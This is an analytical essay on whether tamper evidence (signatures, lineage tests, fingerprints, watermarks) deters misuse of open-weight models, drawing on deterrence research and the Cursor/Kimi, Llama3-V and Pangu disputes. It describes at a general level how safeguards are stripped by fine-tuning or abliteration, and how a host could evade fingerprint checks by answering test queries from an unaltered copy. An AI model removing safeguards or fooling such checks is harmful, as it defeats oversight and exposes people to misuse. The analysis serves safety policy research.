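# Whether tamper evidence deters misuse of open-weight AI models that are run in private

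## What is tamper evidence for an AI model?

Tamper evidence is any sign that someone has altered an object. It does not prevent the alteration. For AI models, the term covers several techniques for showing that a model differs from the version its developer released, or for identifying the released model it descends from. Researchers have proposed them chiefly for open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run on their own hardware without the developer's knowledge. Part of their appeal is the hope that the prospect of discovery will discourage misuse.

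### Open weights and stripped models

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. A developer sets them through long and costly training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. "Open-source" is a broader term that does not apply to most open-weight models, because their developers withhold the training data or part of the code. Users can run and change such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

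A company that runs a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, sees incoming requests, and can bar a customer or withdraw a faulty version. The release of an open-weight model cannot be undone (Özcan and colleagues). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when the paper appeared.

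Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that after release, developers cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse back to its source. This is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself.

Before release, developers train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests. Some also ship separate filters that screen requests and answers, but anyone with the weights can leave those switched off. A stripped model is an open-weight model whose built-in safeguards someone has removed. One way to remove them is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of new examples, in this case examples of compliance with harmful requests. Another is abliteration, which edits the weights directly so that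 the model can no longer produce one pattern of internal activity that refusals depend on heavily.

Efforts to make safeguards hard to remove have so far had little success. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack on it, while losing at most a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and republish it for people who lack the skill to do so themselves.

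### The lock and the sealed jar

A lock on a cupboard is tamper-resistant because it makes entry difficult. The seal on a jar of jam is tamper-evident because the next person to pick up the jar can see if it has been broken, even though a child could break it.

American drug regulators learned to distinguish tamper resistance from tamper evidence after a series of poisonings. In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died from Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then required "tamper-resistant" packages for medicines sold without prescription. Three more people died in 1986 and two in 1991. The 1991 deaths involved Sudafed capsules in packaging that met the standard. The signs of tampering were "both numerous and conspicuous", according to the FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998), but the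 buyers took the capsules anyway. The 1998 rule required a seal on the capsules. It also replaced "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident" on labels, because the old word implied that a package was hard to breach and the agency wanted buyers to check for tampering.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Tamper-evident packaging requirements for over-the-counter (OTC) human drug products* currently defines tamper-evident packaging by its ability to provide "visible evidence to consumers that tampering has occurred". It also requires the maker to state on the package which seals it should have. A buyer who does not know what the intact package looks like cannot notice a missing part.

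Both conditions apply to AI models. Someone has to check the model, and that person needs a reference for the unaltered original. But a seal on medicine protects a buyer who fears a stranger's interference and so has good reason to check. When someone tampers with a model for personal use on a private computer, the tamperer and the user are the same person, so there is no separate buyer to protect.

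### Four kinds of evidence

Depending on the tamper-evidence technique, an examiner needs the model's file, its weights, the ability to query the model, or a sample of its output.

The simplest form of tamper evidence is a check on the model's file. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different string. A digital signature ties the hash to the signer's identity. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) introduced a common tool for signing models on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Developers sign a model during training, and others check the signature when the model reaches a public repository, when they choose it for an application, and when they use it to make another model. Maruseac and colleagues note that without a signature, nothing on a repository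 such as Hugging Face indicates that an uploaded file matches what training produced.

Thakur and Khoury (2026) observe in *Training Leaves Traces* that a hash breaks after any change to the weights. A copy compressed to fit a laptop therefore fails the check just as an abliterated copy does, and the failure doesn't show what the original file was. A redistributor can also leave the signature off, or sign the abliterated version under another name. In the second case the check succeeds, but it confirms only that the file is what that signer issued. The usual tool compares a signature with a claimed identity, as shown by the instructions in *Taming the Wild West of ML*, an announcement from Sigstore, the open-source signing project on which the tool relies. The announcement promises to make models "tamper resistant", but a signature doesn't prevent anyone from editing them.

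Lineage tests look for family resemblance in the weights themselves. The one that Thakur and Khoury propose relies on the design of modern networks, which are stacks of blocks, each adding a correction to the data that passes through it. For each block the examiner multiplies the matrices that compute the correction into one square matrix M of width d, then splits it:

M = (tr(M)/d) · I + E

Here I is the identity matrix and tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries. The first term appears in any trained network of this design, so it is not evidence that two models are related, and the test discards it. The remainder E is specific to one trained model. The examiner scales each block's E to unit length, takes its inner product with the E of the corresponding block in the other model, and averages over all blocks. The score is near 1 if one model derives from the other and near 0 if they are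 unrelated. A pair counts as related only if it scores higher than the reference model does against every model in a set known to be independent of it.

On a small language model of about 30 million parameters, the score separated 21 pairs of ancestor and descendant from 24 unrelated pairs without error. It also correctly sorted ten public models into three descendants of LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and seven independent models of the same design. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units, which can disguise a copy without changing its behaviour, did not change the score. The evidence is still thin for a test that might have to support an accusation. With n independent models for comparison, the lowest false-positive probability the method can guarantee is 1/(n+1), so it needs 19 of them to reach the customary 5 per cent. Both models must also have the same number of blocks and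 the same block width.

The score is also symmetric, so it shows that two models share an ancestor but not which came from which. Ogawa (2026) infers the direction in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training texts, and the model's descendants inherit the increase. By comparing these probabilities across models, Ogawa builds a family tree that includes the direction of descent, without access to the weights. Ogawa notes that the stated origins of fine-tuned models currently rest on self-reports.

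Often the examiner has neither the file nor the weights, because someone has put the altered model behind a website or a programming interface. A fingerprint is a distinctive behaviour or weight pattern that identifies a model or its descendants, and a behavioural one can be checked using only the answers to queries. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a hidden signature that the owner implants before release, spread over many answers, and later recovers by asking ordinary-looking questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs no implant. The tester sends the same varied prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and a set of control models, then checks whether the suspect and parent agree more often than expected from the controls. A fixed threshold would not work because heavy fine-tuning lowers agreement, and a result within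 the controls' range is inconclusive. Tests that rely on answers are generally weaker than those with access to the weights, which *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes to outputs being more random and less stable than parameters.

An output watermark requires the least from an examiner, who needs only a text or an image. It is a hidden statistical signal, such as a slight preference for some words, that a detector can pick up in a long enough passage. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) studies a detector that compares how probable a text is under the marked model with how probable it is under the same model without the mark. The detector raised no false alarms on 500 unmarked texts from each of the two models tested. Some watermarks are added by the software that picks each word, and a user can turn these off. Others are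 built into the weights, but common modifications can make even those undetectable.

### Changed, descended, responsible

"Evidence of tampering" can show whether someone changed a model, which model it came from, or who is responsible. There are more techniques for showing some of these than others.

| Evidence | What the examiner needs | Was it changed? | Which model did it come from? | Who is responsible? |
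|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | The file, plus the original's hash or signature | Yes, down to a single bit | Only if the file is unaltered | At most the signer |
| Lineage test | The weights, or in some versions the probabilities | At most that the two models differ | Shared ancestry, sometimes direction | No answer |
| Fingerprint | Answers to queries | No answer | A probable source model | No answer |
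| Output watermark | The text or image | No answer | The model that carried the mark | No answer |

None of the four establishes that a model has lost its safeguards. To learn that, someone must put harmful requests to it and compare its answers with those of the original. The last column is nearly empty because mathematical analysis of weights or text can identify a model but not a person or company. Identifying them takes other records, such as the account that uploaded the file or the brand on the product. The word "attribution" tends to obscure this step. Tse and colleagues say provenance techniques make anonymous misuse harder and support attribution after the event, but they list as unsettled the question of who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harm. Casper and colleagues add that such models often pass between many parties in several jurisdictions, which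 makes accountability harder to establish.

Evidence that a model has been modified does not prove wrongdoing. Developers publish weights largely so that others will adapt them, and many use standard licences, such as MIT and Apache, that allow modification and do not restrict particular applications. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) found that popular Hugging Face models carried a wide variety of terms restricting their use, although in September 2022 only 0.54 per cent of the site's model repositories used OpenRAIL, a family of licences written for that purpose. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms are effective, citing the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models despite an express prohibition.

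The loss of safeguards does not prove intent. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals by accident, so a firm whose customer-service model answers questions it should decline may only have trained it on old support tickets. Some people also remove safeguards on purpose for good reasons. Security testers, for example, do it to learn what an attacker could get from a released model.

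### What developers report

Few developers have written about provenance. Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, as of October 2025, among those that had released general-purpose models that year. They read the technical report or model card for each one's most popular model, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They added image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes (the paper's text counts five, its table six). None of the sixteen documents in the table mentioned tamper-resistant training or provenance techniques, a category in which the review includes watermarks for models, lineage tests and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. The documents for six of the ten organisations' models gave at least a sentence to data curation for safety.

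The review recorded only whether a report discussed a technique, not whether the technique worked, and it notes that "no mention" does not imply "not implemented". Developers may not use these methods, may use them without saying so, or may be waiting for ones that work. The report on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano model is among the sixteen, yet NVIDIA tells developers elsewhere that it signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue. Signing is not one of the three measures the review describes, so the count misses it.

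If developers' silence about watermarks and implanted fingerprints does mean that they release models without them, they cannot add either one to copies that people have already downloaded. An examiner with access to such a copy can still compare its hashes, weights or answers with those of the original model.

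## What must happen before evidence of tampering deters anyone?

An examiner must first obtain the suspect copy, or something it has produced, to compare with the original. Someone must then run the comparison, and the result must lead to consequences for the person responsible. A would-be offender who expects any of these steps to fail has little reason to fear the evidence.

### The five steps

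Evidence of tampering leads to a penalty only if all of the following happen:

1. Someone able to act sees the altered model or its outputs.
2. Someone tests what they have seen.
3. The test gives the right answer.
4. Investigators identify the person or company responsible.
5. A court, regulator, employer or customer penalises that person or company.

The probability of a penalty, p, is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

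p = P(observed) × P(tested) × P(test is right) × P(identified) × P(sanctioned)

The first factor is the probability that someone sees the model or its outputs. Each later factor is conditional on the steps before it, so P(tested) is the probability of a test once someone has seen them. The formula therefore doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

*Deterrence*, Nagin's review of research on crime and punishment, similarly describes the certainty of punishment as a product of conditional probabilities: arrest given a crime, prosecution given arrest, conviction given prosecution, and a sanction given conviction. Starting with arrest works for burglary, because the householder comes home to a broken window and calls the police. When someone alters a model on a private computer, nobody else may ever learn about it, so it helps to split the first step into smaller ones.

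The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not measured. One column describes a company that sells a product built on an altered model, and another describes a person who runs a stripped model at home. The last column gives the largest factor by which the home user's p could increase if that step alone became certain.

| Step | Company | Private user | Largest possible gain for the private user's p |
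|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.9 | 0.01 | 100-fold |
| Tested | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10-fold |
| Test is right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05-fold |
| Identified | 1 | 0.05 | 20-fold |
| Sanctioned | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2-fold |
| **p** | **0.342** | **about 1 in 42,000** | |

The company faces a risk of about one in three. Its name is on the product, so identifying it takes no work. The private user's risk is negligible, at 1 in 42,000, and a test that never erred would raise it only to 1 in 40,000. Increasing the observation probability from 0.01 to 0.1 would raise the risk tenfold, to about 1 in 4,200.

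Because p is the product of five probabilities, it can never exceed the observation probability. Even if every later step were certain, the private user in the example would face a risk of only 1 in 100. The other four factors also cap p, but a government can raise the later ones by paying for laboratories and investigators. That spending has no effect on cases that never reach them.

The formula counts a test as right if it catches an altered model, but the test must also clear unaltered ones, and false alarms become a serious problem when someone scans outputs in bulk. The formula also counts only punishments that start from tamper evidence. A fraudster who uses a stripped model may be caught because a victim complains or a bank keeps records, and would run the same risk with an unmarked model or no model at all.

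### Fingerprinting research starts after the suspect is found

Most technical work on fingerprints is about how accurate the test is. Papers usually include a threat model, which describes the adversary and what the defender can see and do. In these threat models, the defender already has a suspect.

*LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's owner can test whether a suspect model, offered for sale through a programming interface, is a stolen copy. The owner's part begins "Upon identifying a suspect model", and the paper does not cover how the owner identifies one. The owner sends the suspect model specially constructed inputs and scores the responses. On five tasks, including image classification and weather forecasting data, the method reached an AUC between 0.80 and 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.85 for the earlier general-purpose method. (AUC is the chance that a test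 scores a randomly chosen pirated copy above a randomly chosen independent model, so 0.5 is guesswork.) These were small specialised networks rather than language models. Even if the gain carried over to language models, it would make the test more accurate without making misuse more likely to be observed.

Work on language models also assumes that the tester can query the suspect model. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) assumes that the owner sees only the final text, without probabilities, the operator's hidden instructions or any knowledge of the model's later training, but the suspect is still a "suspect service" with a public text interface. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) begins its verification step with "Given a suspect model". If the tester can't see the model's probabilities, the method needs many answers to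 each prompt to estimate how often the model outputs one word rather than another. An outside tester can't send any of these queries to a model that runs only on its user's laptop.

To check for an implanted fingerprint, the owner still needs access to the suspect model. *From Bits to Beliefs* describes two earlier methods that train a model to give secret responses to secret instructions, which the owner later sends to the suspect model. One of them, Scalable Fingerprinting, uses plausible but uncommon responses so that an owner can implant many of them without making the model worse. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents fingerprints for image classifiers that are designed to survive fine-tuning and similar changes. Here too the owner queries "a target model" they can already access, and lineage tests require even more access.

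*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) describes an owner who supplies a model to a hosting company and wants to check that the company hasn't changed it. The owner knows exactly where the model is, so the observation probability is close to 1. Even so, a dishonest host can learn to recognise the test queries and answer them from an untouched copy while serving the altered model to everyone else.

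The assumption is reasonable for commercial piracy, the problem most of these papers address. A pirate who wants paying customers has to let strangers use the model, and the owner can be one of those strangers. The assumption becomes a mistake only when someone cites a fingerprint's accuracy as evidence that it will deter private use.

### When the threat outweighs the gain

A risk of punishment deters only if it is large enough relative to what the offender stands to gain. The standard way of putting this comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats an offence as a choice like any other. A person commits it if the expected utility is greater than the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker writes the expected utility as

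EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

Here Y is the offender's income from the offence, including any psychological satisfaction. The punishment, converted into money, is f, and the function U turns money into utility. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, U is a straight line and the expression reduces to Y − pf. If the best alternative is worth A, that person is deterred when Y − pf is less than A. Writing S for the sanction and G for the gain over the alternative, Y − A, the condition is

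p × S > G

Suppose the company in the example earns $100,000 more from an altered model than from the original. With p at 0.342, a sanction worth a little over $292,000 is enough to deter it. If the altered model is worth only $100 more to the private user than the alternative, the sanction would have to exceed $4.2 million.

One apparent solution is to impose enormous penalties on the few private users who are caught. In Becker's model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, only the product of p and S matters. Catching people costs money, so the cheapest policy is to let p fall close to zero and raise S to compensate. Becker suggests that this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicted offenders severely but caught few of them.

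The policy works less well if offenders like risk. In Becker's model, a given percentage rise in the probability of conviction deters such offenders more than the same percentage rise in the punishment. The reverse is true for people who dislike risk. Becker cited studies of seven felonies across American states in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect, and inferred that offenders prefer risk. But Nagin points out that comparisons between states in the 1960s and 1970s could not separate cause from effect, because crime rates influence punishment too. They also did not distinguish the crimes that prison deters from those it prevents by keeping offenders locked up.

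### Certainty and severity

Later, better-designed studies give little support to the idea that a harsh enough sanction can make up for a tiny chance of being caught.

Of the five studies of imprisonment that Nagin singles out as convincing, two found that longer sentences had little or no deterrent effect. In Richmond, Virginia, Project Exile sent people with felony records who committed gun crimes to federal court, where they faced much longer sentences. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared adult with juvenile arrests for homicide, and Richmond's gun homicide rate with that of cities on a similar trend. They found no apparent deterrent effect. David Lee and Justin McCrary used individual crime histories from Florida to look for a sudden fall in offending at 18, when adult courts take over and penalties rise sharply. The fall was very small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

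The clearest effect of severe punishment came from California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions with people who had one and had been tried for a second, but were convicted of a lesser offence. The group at risk of the long sentence had about 20 per cent fewer arrests, a modest reduction given the length of the sentence and their realistic chance of being caught. The cost of the imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

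Evidence on whether a higher chance of being caught deters crime comes mostly from changes in policing. In a randomised experiment, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd had police patrol some high-crime places about twice as much as others, and crime calls to the police fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Another study in Nagin's review used terror alerts in Washington, when police moved officers to the area around the National Mall for reasons unrelated to local crime. Police presence there rose by an estimated 50 per cent during high alerts, and crime fell significantly.

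Other reviews reach similar conclusions about severity, but some are less confident about deterrence in general. An earlier review, Nagin's *Deterrence* (2013), found that lengthening already long sentences has at most a modest effect. Durlauf and Nagin see very substantial evidence that certainty of punishment has a large effect. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) calls the evidence for deterrence mixed, because crime responds to police numbers but there is far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last, and says people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect whether they break rules. The finding most relevant to private use is that even draconian punishment does not deter offenders who think they have only a slim chance of being caught. It appears in *Five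 Things About Deterrence* (2016), the National Institute of Justice's summary of Nagin's work for American policymakers.

The results on policing also may not carry over to tamper evidence. Nagin distinguishes between police who prevent crime by being visibly present, whom he calls sentinels, and police who catch offenders afterwards. He thinks most deterrence comes from the sentinels. Strong evidence that catching offenders deters others is limited, and he doubts that better investigation raises the risk of arrest by much. Tamper evidence is closer to investigation, since it is used after someone has altered or misused a model. His review also describes what happened when the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force in September 1944. Robberies rose sharply, but fraud, which depends less on whether police are on the street, changed less. Misuse of a model on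 a private computer is more like fraud.

DNA registers are a closer analogy, because they also link a trace to its source. Anker, Doleac and Landersø, in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, studied a Danish reform of May 2005 that let police add anyone charged with a fairly serious crime to the national register. Within months, police went from registering 4 per cent of charged people to almost 40 per cent. The researchers compared people charged shortly before the reform with people charged after it, leaving out the summer when police were still adopting the new rules. Registration cut the chance of a new offence within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 per cent.

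A DNA register also makes crimes easier to solve, so recorded reoffending can rise even as real reoffending falls. To account for this, the researchers separated out charges that police filed too soon after a crime for a DNA match to have helped. They found that registration made police 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to identify the offender. From the effects on detection and reoffending, they calculated an elasticity of −2.7 over three years, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in the probability of detection reduced crime by 2.7 per cent.

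That is a large effect, and it is the best available evidence that attribution can deter. But the Danish register helped police identify offenders whose crimes were already likely to be noticed. A burglary victim reports the crime, and police collect a sample from the scene. Anker and colleagues note that the register can only work if police gather such samples. Similarly, Doleac (2012) found that larger DNA databases in the United States reduced crime most in categories where police are likely to collect forensic evidence, such as murder, rape and vehicle theft. A model that someone runs at home leaves no equivalent scene unless its outputs reach other people.

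The elasticity also cannot be applied to very small risks. In the worked example, a perfect test raises the private user's p by about 5 per cent. With an elasticity of −2.7, misuse would fall by 14 per cent. But the absolute rise in risk is about 1 in 800,000, which nobody would notice.

### The risk that offenders perceive

Strictly, the p in Becker's condition should be the offender's own estimate of the probability of punishment. A fingerprint that a person doesn't know about won't change their behavior, even if it would lead to certain punishment. It may help investigators catch them, but it can't deter anyone until the developer or the authorities tell people that it exists. The developer can announce the fingerprint without revealing the secret instructions that trigger it.

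Publicity might deter people more than the true risk of detection would justify. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) summarises an argument by Steven Durlauf and Nagin that starts from people's tendency to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. Where people think detection very unlikely, a small rise in the perceived probability can have a large effect on behaviour, which might justify advertising as a deterrent. This is probably the best case for marking models to deter private users, because it requires only that they believe somebody might be watching, even if the observation probability stays the same.

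Nagin's review also includes evidence that a higher perceived risk of punishment may not reduce crime. Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young Americans to study young men as they reached the age at which adult courts would try them. On average, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. Her study concerned jail rather than arrest, and Nagin thinks the two may deter differently, partly because people can lose their reputation or livelihood through arrest alone.

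A warning about fingerprints would also have to be believable, but anyone who can install a model at home can work out that a fingerprint is useless to an examiner who can't query the model. A warning about a watermark in the outputs is more believable, at least to users who plan to send those outputs to other people. If no prosecutions follow, either warning will probably stop deterring people.

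### Displacement

People who hear that one model carries a mark also learn which model to avoid. In Becker's theory of crime, the number of offences a person commits depends partly on how likely and how severe the punishment is for competing offences, and he cites evidence that offenders switch between them. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model could most obviously switch to another model.

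The condition p × S > G, that the expected penalty exceeds the gain, is misleading unless G specifies what the gain is measured against. Suppose a scammer values a newly released, marked model at $100 and an older, unmarked one at $95, and would make nothing by giving up scams. The marked model is worth only $5 more than the older one, so an expected penalty of $6 is enough to make the scammer switch. The developer could truthfully report that the mark deterred misuse of the model, but the scammer would still be running scams with the older one, and the victims would be hardly better off. To end the scams, the expected penalty would have to exceed $100 for the marked model and $95 for the unmarked one.

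Displacement is not inevitable. Nagin reports that Anthony Braga reviewed nine evaluations of intensive policing in high-crime places. Seven found significant reductions in crime, none found material displacement to the immediately surrounding streets, and some found that crime fell there too. But a drug market that moves has to find a new place and persuade buyers to follow, while someone switching models has to download a different file. Copies released without marks will remain available for as long as people keep them.

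The Danish DNA register is harder to escape than a mark in a model. Someone whose DNA police have on file runs a higher risk of being caught for any crime where they leave a trace, and Anker and colleagues found that registration reduced property, violent and weapons offences. A mark in a model identifies only that model and its descendants, so an offender can avoid the extra risk by using an unrelated one.

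## Does it deter companies that build on open models under their own name?

If the risk of discovery deters anyone, it should deter a company that sells a product under its own name, because its customers can query the product and know whom to blame. The best-documented case is Cursor, an American company that released a coding model in March 2026 without saying that it had built it on a Chinese one.

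### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, whose legal name is Anysphere, makes a program of the same name for writing software with AI models. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, which leaves it little freedom to set its prices. A model of its own would ease the problem. On 19 March 2026 it launched Composer 2 at $0.50 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6.

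Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, attributed the model's gains to "our first continued pretraining run". Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Continuing it requires a model that has already been pretrained, so an attentive reader could have guessed that Composer 2 was built on an existing model. The post didn't name that model, and readers could naturally have assumed it was an earlier one of Cursor's own.

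It took only hours to discover that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, had released in January. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that a developer, Fynn, inspected the responses from Cursor's programming interface and found the internal name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The letters "rl" probably stand for reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that Cursor had added. The Decoder instead credits Moonshot employees who examined the model, but a letter to Cursor's chief executive from the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) also attributes the discovery to an independent developer.

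By 21 March two senior people at Cursor had confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog" and promised to do better with the next model. The launch post still did not mention Kimi on 6 April. *A technical report on Composer 2*, a separate post by Rush, named Kimi K2.5 as the base and thanked the team behind it.

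Moonshot congratulated Cursor instead of complaining, in a public statement on 20 March that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced. Moonshot said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

### Did Cursor break the licence?

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one extra paragraph, which users quoted on the forum Hacker News when the model came out. It requires any commercial product or service that uses the model or a derivative of it to "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface" if the product or service has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot's published licence for the related model Kimi K2 has the same clause, with that model's name.

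Cursor had a little over a million users a day, far below the limit on users, but it exceeded the limit on revenue. *Cursor Ships Composer 2* reports that Cursor's sales in February 2026 were running at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is eight times the threshold. If the public licence governed Cursor's use of the model, Cursor would seem to have breached it by calling the model simply Composer 2 in its product.

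Cursor answered that it held its commercial licence through Fireworks. A copyright owner can agree different terms with a particular customer. In its statement, Moonshot confirmed that an agreement existed but did not say whether the agreement removed the duty to display the name. The House committees have asked Cursor for its communications with Moonshot and Fireworks about licensing, so the answer may come out.

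The internal name showed that Composer 2 descended from Kimi K2.5. A fingerprint could have shown the same thing, but neither can show whether the owner had given permission. In this case the owner already knew about the use. The discovery was news to Cursor's customers, but the licence gave them no rights against the company.

Moonshot has since relied more on contracts with companies it can identify. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) describes the terms for its next large open-weight model, Kimi K3, released in July. A business that sells access to models and has group revenue above $20 million over any twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. Moonshot can find such businesses without a fingerprint because they advertise the models they host.

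### What exposure cost

The most serious consequence for Cursor appeared to be the congressional inquiry, which began on 29 April. The House committees asked for internal messages about whether and when to tell customers, investors and regulators where the model came from. But their main concern was the spread of Chinese models in American software. Moonshot is one of three Chinese companies that American developers had accused in February of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy their models' abilities.

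Airbnb received a letter on the same day, although it had said publicly that it used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was "fast and cheap" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). The investigation therefore covered both a company that had disclosed its base model and one that hadn't.

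There is also no visible sign of commercial damage. In May Cursor launched Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi base (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). In August SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor at an implied value of $60 billion, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Investors had valued the company at $29.3 billion before the row. The price reflects much besides Composer 2, so exposure may have done some harm, but any harm was small relative to the other factors.

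The House committees published their findings in November. Cursor had told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models, citing geopolitical risk, and by November it was also training a larger model from scratch with SpaceX. If Cursor does abandon Kimi, the reason will be that the base model is Chinese, which would have troubled Congress even if the launch post had named the model.

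Cursor was almost certain to be exposed, as it turned out, so any penalty larger than the gain from not naming Kimi should have deterred it. The Decoder suggests that the gain was avoiding an admission that Cursor could not build a leading model from scratch, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The penalty was a few days of criticism and an apology. A more accurate test would have made no difference, because the probability of exposure was already about as high as it could go.

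All of this assumes that somebody at Cursor weighed the risk. Sanger's word "miss" suggests an oversight, and a company that wanted secrecy would probably have changed a model name that any developer could read. If nobody made a conscious decision, the prospect of discovery could not have influenced it. Or Cursor's staff may have considered the matter and thought that few people would care.

Political pressure may give companies more reason to hide which model they built on. In November the US government was considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. Officials hoped to discourage the practice by shaming companies rather than banning it. But a legal duty to disclose would make an omission like Cursor's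 illegal rather than just embarrassing, and evidence of a model's origin would then be useful in court.

### Two earlier disputes

Before Cursor, a small team that included Stanford students faced a similar accusation. In May 2024 they released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images, and presented it as their own extension of Meta's Llama 3. Users noticed that its code and configuration closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

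MiniCPM's developers then tested whether Llama3-V could read the ancient characters on a collection of bamboo slips at Tsinghua. They had trained their own model to do this with images they had scanned and labelled themselves and had not published, so an unrelated model should have failed. Llama3-V could read the characters, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. Llama3-V's makers at first disputed the accusation, but within days two of them apologised publicly and the team withdrew the model.

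That fingerprint came from private training data and was not planted deliberately. Many developers have private data that could serve the same purpose. The test depended on the original developer's help, because an outsider would not have known which obscure skill to check.

The second dispute, over Huawei's open-weight model Pangu Pro MoE, ended without an admission. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI measured how widely the values in certain of the model's weight matrices were spread, and how that spread changed from layer to layer. It reported a correlation of 0.927 with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B and concluded that Huawei had built on Qwen instead of training from scratch. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had continued the training of another company's model, but acknowledged reusing some open-source code and said it had complied with the licences. Someone claiming to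 work on the Pangu team then anonymously accused colleagues of passing off other companies' models as their own, but this remains unproven.

The weight of a 0.927 correlation depends on how high unrelated models of similar design would score. HonestAGI's method had no established standing, and Huawei could easily reject it. Of the three disputes, this one had the evidence most like the statistical tests that researchers propose, and it was the only one in which the accused admitted nothing. Cursor gave in when confronted with a readable name, and the Llama3-V team gave in after a demonstration that anyone could understand. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but in public disputes it seems to matter a good deal whether non-experts can follow the evidence.

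### A different mark for each host

In the Cursor and Llama3-V cases, the models' origins came to light by accident. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes making detection deliberate and attaching a penalty to it. The name stands for three properties a model should have: open-access (people can run it on their own hardware), monetizable (the owner earns money from each use) and loyal (it works only for uses the owner allows).

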